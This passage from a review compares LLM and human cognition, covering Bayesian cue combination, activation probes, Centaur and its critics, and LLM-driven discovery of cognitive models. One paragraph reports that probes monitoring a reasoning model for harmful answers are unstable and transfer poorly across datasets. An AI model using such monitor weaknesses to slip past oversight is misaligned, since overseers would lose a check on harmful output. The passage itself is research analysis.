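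In some cases, researchers can learn more from behaviour by looking at how the fitted parameters change. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, had nine models estimate quantities such as the position of a mark on a line or the ratio of two lengths. People's estimates in such tasks are usually drawn towards the middle of the range, and so were those of some models. A Bayesian observer behaves this way because it combines an uncertain measurement x with a prior expectation m:

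estimate = (1 − p)x + pm

The weight on the prior is p = τ_p/(τ_p + τ_x), where τ_p is the precision of the prior and τ_x is the precision of the measurement.

A fit in a single condition can't show that a model works like this, because the formula is a straight line. If the answers follow 0.6x + 0.2, the observer might have a prior centred on 0.5 with a weight of 0.4, but a fixed habit of shading answers towards 0.5, with no representation of uncertainty, could mimic this.

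Ma and colleagues therefore changed the conditions and recorded whether p moved in the predicted direction. Blurring an image should raise p by lowering τ_x, and giving the model a longer history of earlier trials should raise p by strengthening the prior. Their consistency score adds a point for each shift in the predicted direction and subtracts one for each shift in the opposite direction. It adds nothing if the model almost ignores the stimulus. With five manipulations on three tasks, scores can range from −15 to 15, and more accurate models generally scored higher.

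This is harder to produce with a fixed habit, but the score ignores the size of each change. If p went up or down at random, the score would have a standard deviation of about 3.9, so a score of 4 or 5 means little. One manipulation was an instruction to "behave like a Bayesian observer", so a shift there may only show that the model followed it. The score also can't test selective influence, because p depends only on the ratio of τ_p to τ_x, and so the fit can't show whether blurring an image made the measurement less precise or the prior stronger.

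The study also gave models the same quantity as both text and an image. If the errors in the text and image estimates are independent, the best weighted average gives each estimate a weight proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of its error. An image estimate with twice the σ of the text estimate should therefore get 20% of the weight. GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect at judging distances in a maze from text, but it gave the image too much weight when it had both.

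Llama-4 Maverick did better than the best weighted average of its separate text and image estimates, so it can't simply be averaging the two. Behaviour can rule out a simple process in this way, but Ma and colleagues stress that explaining how the models do combine text and images would take further work on their mechanisms.

### Looking for a fitted memory in the activations

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) starts with a behavioural model and then examines the activations. In its game, one of four buttons turns red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, some of which may be blocked, and then names the button that favours red. People were right in about 61% of games, compared with 67.8% for the best possible strategy.

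The researchers fitted a model in which evidence from each round enters a memory. A parameter β sets how the memory weights that evidence. All rounds count equally when β is zero, recent rounds count more when it is positive, and early rounds count more when it is negative. Another parameter describes how decisively the player follows the memory in the final choice. With more reasoning, language models usually moved towards a β of zero and became more decisive. The shift in β agrees with the nearly uniform kernels in the letter-counting study.

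Guiomar and colleagues then examined gpt-oss-20b, a model with public weights, in 50 games at high reasoning effort and 50 at low effort. In one game, the evidence favoured button C at first and switched to A around round 11. The fitted memory also switched to A at high effort but continued to favour C at low effort. The activations showed a similar difference. At high effort, they were closest to the model's typical activations for choosing C until round 11, and to those for choosing A from round 14 onwards. At low effort, they stayed near those for choosing C.

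This prediction about the inside of a network came from a model of behaviour. But the probes in this study decoded which button the network was choosing, not the fitted memory or β. The activations came from the last five reasoning tokens of each round, and the path through the example game came from layer 1, close to the input. If the reasoning ended with the name of a button, the probe might have picked up only that name. A better test would use rounds in which the network chooses the same button but the fitted memory favours it to different degrees.

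Probes trained at one level of reasoning effort also failed at the other, even within the same game. Guiomar and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and suggest interventions as the next step. An intervention could, for example, push the activations towards A in an early round. If a fitted β of zero describes a real memory, this push should have the same effect on the final choice as an equal push in a later round.

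The way researchers average activations can also affect what they see, as it did for neurons. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, used probes to predict whether a reasoning model would give a harmful answer. When a probe read one token at a time, its estimate changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their preferred method keeps each internal feature's strongest value so far, which makes the estimates much more stable and more accurate. But it can turn a brief spike into a lasting change, so a smooth curve from such a probe doesn't show that the network accumulates anything smoothly.

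Transfer was unreliable in this study too. For one version of Gemma 4, a probe trained on one collection of harmful and harmless requests had an area under the ROC curve of only 0.31 on another collection, so it tended to give harmless answers higher harm scores than harmful ones. The same method gave 0.88 for a Qwen model.

### Reward prediction errors

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Many models of learning use it to update the value of an option, and dopamine neurons seem to signal it. Two studies report something similar in language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for a form of learning driven by reward prediction errors. Sparse autoencoders split a network's activations into many features, few of which are active at once.

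*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small set of units, which it calls dopamine neurons, that encode prediction errors while a model solves a problem. The researchers divided each solution into paragraphs. After each paragraph, they had the model complete the solution many times and used the share of correct answers as the value, V, of that point. The prediction error for paragraph t is

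δ_t = γV_t − V_(t−1)

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If 40% of completions were correct before a paragraph and 80% after it, the error is +0.4 when γ is 1. The researchers then trained a probe to predict δ from the activations.

This definition improves on a parameter fitted to choices because the researchers measured the prediction error separately for each paragraph. But they trained the probe only on paragraphs with an error larger than 0.3 in either direction, leaving out the small changes that a graded signal should also track. Large changes may be visible in the text, for example when the model writes that it has found a mistake. A unit that responds to such phrases would predict δ without computing a value or comparing it with an expectation.

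An intervention could separate these possibilities. If the units carry a prediction error that the model uses, raising their activity after a paragraph should make the model more likely to continue with the approach taken in that paragraph, even if the paragraph contains no sign of success. Changing their activity should also have little effect on the model's general fluency or its knowledge of the subject.

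### Interventions on a criterion

Dong and colleagues' push towards "yes" changed the signal detection criterion across several benchmarks, as expected, but hardly affected sensitivity. This result meets much of what the intervention and transfer tests require.

However, a criterion is easy to move, because adding the same amount to the log-odds of "yes" on every trial changes the answers in the same way as lowering the criterion, wherever in the network it is added. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can control the criterion, but not that they have found a stored threshold that the model compares with its evidence. Vectors that represent an injected concept can accidentally have the same effect as a lower criterion, as the small Llama model's answers to unrelated questions showed.

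Changing sensitivity in a predictable way would be more informative, because a constant push towards one answer can't change it. Laubrock's study offers a possible case, because probes separated AI-written texts from human ones much better than the models' answers did. If researchers strengthened the activity that the probe reads and the model's d′ rose while its criterion stayed the same, they would have good reason to think that this activity can serve as the evidence in the signal detection model. If d′ didn't change, the probe would have found information that the model doesn't use in its answers.

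## What is learned by training neural networks on human choices?

Language models learn to predict text and RTNet learned to recognise digits, and researchers then compared their behaviour with people's. A network can also learn to predict people's choices directly. The visual accumulator model did this with a built-in decision process, but a network can do it without one. Researchers can then compare its predictions with those of the classical equations on the same data.

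### How much of behaviour is predictable?

Researchers usually score such predictions by the average of −ln(p), where p is now the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options again scores 0.69. Suppose someone picks the better of two options on a random 80% of trials. Nobody can predict which trials will be the exceptions, so even a perfect model of this person scores 0.50. A learning model's score of 0.55 is therefore close to the best possible.

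Researchers don't know how accurately real people's choices can be predicted. A flexible neural network can help them estimate this because it can learn almost any relation between past events and the next choice. If the network's prediction error on held-out choices is 0.50 and the learning model's is 0.55, the learning model is missing a predictable pattern. If both have an error of 0.55, the learning model may be complete, or the network may have had too little data to learn what the model misses. Researchers often treat the network's performance as an upper bound for simple models, but a better network or more data could improve on it.

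The gap also doesn't show what the simple model is missing. It could be a better learning rule, or just a habit of alternating between the two keys.

### Tiny recurrent networks

A recurrent network carries information from one trial to the next. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Li, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained very small recurrent networks on the choices of individual animals and people in tasks where the rewards for each option change over time. After each trial, the network receives the last action, its result and the reward. It uses these to update a few numbers, one per unit, and softmax turns those numbers into probabilities for the next choice. A classical learning model has the same structure, except that a researcher writes the update rule.

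Networks with one to four units predicted the animals' choices as well as larger networks did, which suggests that a few numbers are enough to summarise how an animal's past affects its next choice in these tasks. Two units gave the best predictions for two monkeys choosing between options whose payoffs sometimes swapped, and four units were best for 17 mice in a more complicated task. Each network also predicted choices better than every classical model that carried the same number of quantities from trial to trial, out of more than 30 models tested.

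Human choices needed larger networks than animal choices did. Networks with 5 to 20 units fitted best in three tasks with about 900 to 2,000 people each, although networks with two to four units still beat classical models of the same size. The human tasks had more options or more kinds of outcome, so the difference may not be due to species.

A tiny network with one or two units still has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in a classical model. Li and colleagues therefore compared the models on trials they had not used for fitting. The networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to beat the classical models, and some of the improvements were small.

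Most people in such experiments complete only 150 to 200 trials, which is too few to train a network well on one person's choices alone. Li and colleagues therefore trained a large network on everyone's choices, then trained a tiny network for each person to match the large network's probabilities for that person. For one mouse, this method needed 350 trials instead of 3,000 to beat the best classical model. But a tiny network trained this way may partly describe the group instead of the individual.

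### Plotting a strategy

With a single unit and two options, A and B, the network's current preference is one number, the log-odds of choosing A:

L = ln[P(A)/P(B)]

Li and colleagues plotted the change in L after each trial against its value before the trial, with a separate curve for each combination of choice and reward. Suppose a reward for A always moves L a fraction α of the way towards a maximum, L*. Then

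ΔL = α(L* − L)

This is a straight line with a slope of −α that crosses zero at L*. With α = 0.3 and L* = 2, a reward for A raises L by 1.2 when L is −2, by 0.6 when L is 0, and not at all when L is 2. If the curve bends, the learning rate depends on how strongly the animal already prefers one option.

The plots can also distinguish between known strategies. A Bayesian observer who knows that one option is good and the other bad treats a missing reward for A like a reward for B, so the curves for those two outcomes coincide. A learner that updates the value of each option directly from its rewards moves towards indifference when rewards stop. For one monkey, the network's curves looked more like this second learner's, but they also bent, which none of the classical models had predicted.

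Another possible change to the standard equations came from a two-unit network. In classical models, the value of an unrewarded choice usually falls towards zero, but in this network it drifted towards the value of the other option. If the chosen option had a value of 0.8 and the other 0.3, for example, the 0.8 would fall towards 0.3. When Li and colleagues added this rule to a classical model, it predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did.

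They also applied the method to an artificial agent, a network trained to earn rewards in a two-stage task where each action usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other. Earlier researchers had concluded from the agent's choices that it planned using a model of the task. The agent's plot looked more like that of a Bayesian observer tracking which place was currently better, though its exact history of inputs also had a small effect.

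### Are known models recovered?

Li and colleagues use tiny neural networks to find new strategies in real choice data. To test whether the method also recovers known strategies, they simulated choices from learning models and Bayesian observers, then fitted both the networks and the original equations to those choices. The networks predicted the choices as well as the equations that had produced them, and the best network had the correct number of units.

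*Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* reports a similar success with a different method, which penalises a recurrent network for carrying unnecessary information between trials. The penalty leaves the network with a few quantities that researchers can interpret. The method also recovered known models from simulated choices.

These tests show that the networks can represent familiar strategies and that the fitting works when one of those strategies is correct. They can't rule out mimicry, though, so a strategy found in a monkey's choices may not be the only one that fits.

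### Centaur

Unlike the tiny networks, Centaur is a single very large network used for many experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, all rewritten as text. A typical transcript gives the instructions and then lists what the person encountered and chose on each trial. Training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and the model was scored only on how well it predicted the human responses.

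Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants and also tested Centaur on experiments outside the collection. The table gives the average of −ln(p).

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

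In the first test, Centaur beat the specialised cognitive models in all but one experiment. A score of 0.44 means that a model assigned a typical (geometric mean) probability of 64% to the person's actual response, compared with 57% for a score of 0.56.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the cognitive models were at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit these models to each person separately, but here one set of parameters was used for everyone. Centaur could adapt to a new person because its prompt contained that person's earlier choices. Suppose half the participants repeat their last choice 90% of the time and the other half switch 90% of the time. A model with one shared probability of repeating can do no better than an average negative log-likelihood of 0.69 per choice. A model that infers each person's group from the first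 few trials can approach 0.33, even if it has learned nothing else about the task.

The three-option test also put the cognitive model at a disadvantage. Its parameters came from a two-option task, and its score of 0.98 is barely better than guessing among three options (1.10). Centaur had trained on tasks with two options and with more than three. Centaur did better in this test, but the comparison doesn't show how well a cognitive model fitted to the three-option task would have done.

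### Does Centaur use the instructions?

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* argues that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices. Centaur beat the specialised models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them on some other tasks when the researchers removed the earlier choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this further on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They removed only the instructions, kept only the person's choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and on two when it had only the choices. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

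The results from choices alone are the most damaging, because the specialised models had full information about the task. But past choices can contain information about the task. Someone who has pressed J ten times in a row has probably found it rewarding, so accurate predictions from choices alone can reflect learning as well as habit.

The test with false instructions is weaker. Centaur was trained to predict people, and the rest of the transcript showed that the person plainly wasn't always pressing J, so a good predictor should ignore the instruction to do so. It would be fairer to test only the first choice in each session, before the transcript contains any such evidence.

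Centaur did predict better with the original text than in any of the altered conditions, so its predictions depend on the context. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute made this point in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*. Burr added that four tasks can't refute the whole research programme, but thought the criticism had shifted the burden of proof. Centaur's creators did not respond to Live Science's questions. Their original tests on new experiments partly answer the criticism, since patterns learned from one experiment don't always carry over to another. However, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that judging such a model requires examining its training data carefully.

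### Predicting a choice and producing a sequence

Predicting someone's next choice from their real history is easier than making every choice in the task. Palminteri and colleagues had made this point with the model that only repeats past choices, which can predict well but can't adapt when the rewards change. Namazova and colleagues therefore fed Centaur's own choices back to it and compared its behaviour with that of people or a known learner.

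In one task, two slot machines swapped payoffs after 50 trials. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but when each model played the task itself, Llama's play was closer to the learner's. Centaur adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched machines. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur also made more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning the right one. A specialised model did better than Centaur on this test at both prediction and simulation.

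Two studies of Centaur report conflicting results on a task in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not explore more when it had more choices left, and that its performance did not improve over a game the way people's does. Centaur can match people's average score without improving as they do, but the two studies also seem to disagree about exploration. Until someone resolves this, researchers who pilot experiments on Centaur should first check that it produces the effect they want to study.

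### Is prediction an explanation?

Some critics would object to Centaur even if it reproduced human behaviour perfectly. *Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts that Psych-101 is a valuable resource but argues that predicting behaviour isn't the same as explaining it. It also reports that Centaur behaves implausibly when an experiment is changed in simple ways, because nothing in the model imposes the basic limits of human cognition. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

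*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that no serious theory of memory allows memories of events to become easier to recall as time passes. Data showing that pattern would count against such a theory, but a network like Centaur could learn it. By Roberts and Pashler's standard, a good fit from such a network is therefore weak evidence about the underlying process.

Binz and colleagues tested the trained Centaur on a study where people had to predict the moves of other players in economic games. It was right 64% of the time for human players and 35% for artificial ones, much as people were. This is evidence that training on human data taught it something specific to people. But it doesn't answer Orr and colleagues' objection that the same network could have learned different behaviour from different data.

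Orr and colleagues also note that Llama has 7,000 times as many parameters as Psych-101 has choices. This ratio exaggerates the risk of overfitting, because training changed only a set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of Llama's total or about ten per choice, and Centaur also predicted the choices of new participants. Orr and colleagues' concern about the text format is stronger, because people did the original experiments, often with pictures and time limits, while Centaur received written descriptions. Nobody had given people the written versions, so some differences between Centaur and people could come from the format.

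### Turning a prediction gap into an equation

A neural network that isn't based on a theory of human choice can still help researchers improve one. In scientific regret minimisation, they look for choices that the network predicts well and a simple model predicts badly, then revise the simple model to account for them.

Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment where people chose between two products, each with a positive or negative rating from four experts of differing reliability. They first used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of the choices. In that explanation, people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule fitted better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur. Its score on the Akaike information criterion (related to BIC, lower is better) was 181.7,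 compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

The researchers then looked at the ten choices with the largest gap between the two. In all of them, the person had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. They replaced the strict rule with a mixture of two sets of weights:

- counting every expert equally: 1, 1, 1, 1
- favouring the most reliable expert: 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125

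If σ is the share of the second set, a product that only the best expert likes has a value of 1, and a product that only the second and third experts like has a value of 2 − 1.25σ. The first product has the higher value when σ is above 0.8, whereas the strict rule always favours the second. The new model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and its equation is one that people can read. However, the revision was based on the same data used to test it, so the result needs checking on new participants.

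Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two simple rules instead of adding up weighted ratings. The equation their method found can't show this, because it fits both descriptions equally well. Mixing the two rules' weights gives a single weighted sum with the weights 1, 1 − 0.5σ, 1 − 0.75σ and 1 − 0.875σ. The strategy they reject was also a weighted sum, but with weights fixed in advance at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The new equation's improvement over that strategy may therefore mean only that people weigh the experts differently from how the original study assumed.

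### Programs that write cognitive models

Other researchers have a language model write cognitive models as short computer programs instead of training a neural network on human choices. CogFunSearch, which Castro and colleagues introduced in 2025, produces code that a psychologist can read. A language model repeatedly modifies programs, and the search favours those that make the observed choices most probable.

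A program can also score well by using information it should not have, such as the choice it is supposed to predict. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) presents DisCo, a system built to prevent this. DisCo rejects programs that behave randomly or use the current choice or future outcomes. It also prompts the language model to remove parameters that vary too little between people or largely duplicate one another. It fits each program to the first half of a person's trials and scores it on the second half.

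DisCo generated 200 programs in each of five runs per task. The table gives the average BIC for people whose data the search did not use.

| Task | Standard model | DisCo, starting from the standard model | DisCo, starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 255.2 | 221.3 | 240.5 |
| Learning | 76.1 | 74.5 | 70.6 |
| Memory | 61.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |

The standard theory was a helpful starting point for planning, but for learning and memory the search did better without it.

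In the learning task, the standard model explains differences between people by giving each person separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. DisCo's best program uses one learning rate and lets the values of unchosen options fade. It makes the new prediction that when an option becomes the best one, people will be slower to pick it the longer they have ignored it. In the two-unit networks that Li and colleagues fitted to a monkey's choices, the value of the unchosen option also faded after rewarded trials. Forgetting is a good candidate for a direct experiment because two different methods point to it.

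The memory result is less informative than it looks, because the standard model, equal-variance signal detection theory, can already match any pair of hit and false-alarm rates. DisCo's programs received only whether each test word was old or new, so they could not outperform that model by describing the strength of memories better. Their advantage must come from something else, such as fewer parameters, tighter limits on parameter values, or accounting for changes over the course of the test.

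The checks against cheating mattered because a better BIC did not mean that the programs were valid. When Kwon and colleagues turned off both the validity checks and the removal of parameters in one version of the planning task, the average BIC improved from 221 to 158, but 17.8% of the accepted programs behaved randomly and 2.5% used the choice they were predicting. The scores also varied widely between runs. An earlier system, GeCCo, produced a valid final model in only three of five runs on each task, while DisCo did so in all five.

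A program that passes these checks is a legitimate model but may not be the right one. Kwon and colleagues' main tests use human data, for which nobody knows the true equation. Testing whether DisCo can recover a known equation from simulated choices would show how far to trust the new equations it finds. The researchers do report that one parameter, the weight a person gives to planning, was higher in people with higher IQs and lower in older people, as earlier studies had found. The correlations were only about 0.1 to 0.2 in size, but IQ and age were not part of the data that DisCo fitted.

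### Evidence from the brain

Brain recordings can provide stronger evidence about the process. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's activations predicted people's brain activity in a two-stage task better than Llama's did, although Centaur had trained only on behaviour. Like a successful probe, this result shows that the activations contain related information, but it doesn't show that Centaur and the brain use that information in the same way.

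Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025), in *Setting up for failure*, trained recurrent networks to reproduce people's and animals' characteristic errors as well as their correct answers. Errors are useful because two systems that can both solve a task may make different mistakes. The networks' internal activity also matched qualitative features of earlier recordings from macaques. This is better evidence of a shared process than matching behaviour alone, but other networks with the same errors might match those features too. Researchers could choose between such networks by finding an intervention for which they predict different errors and trying it in an animal.
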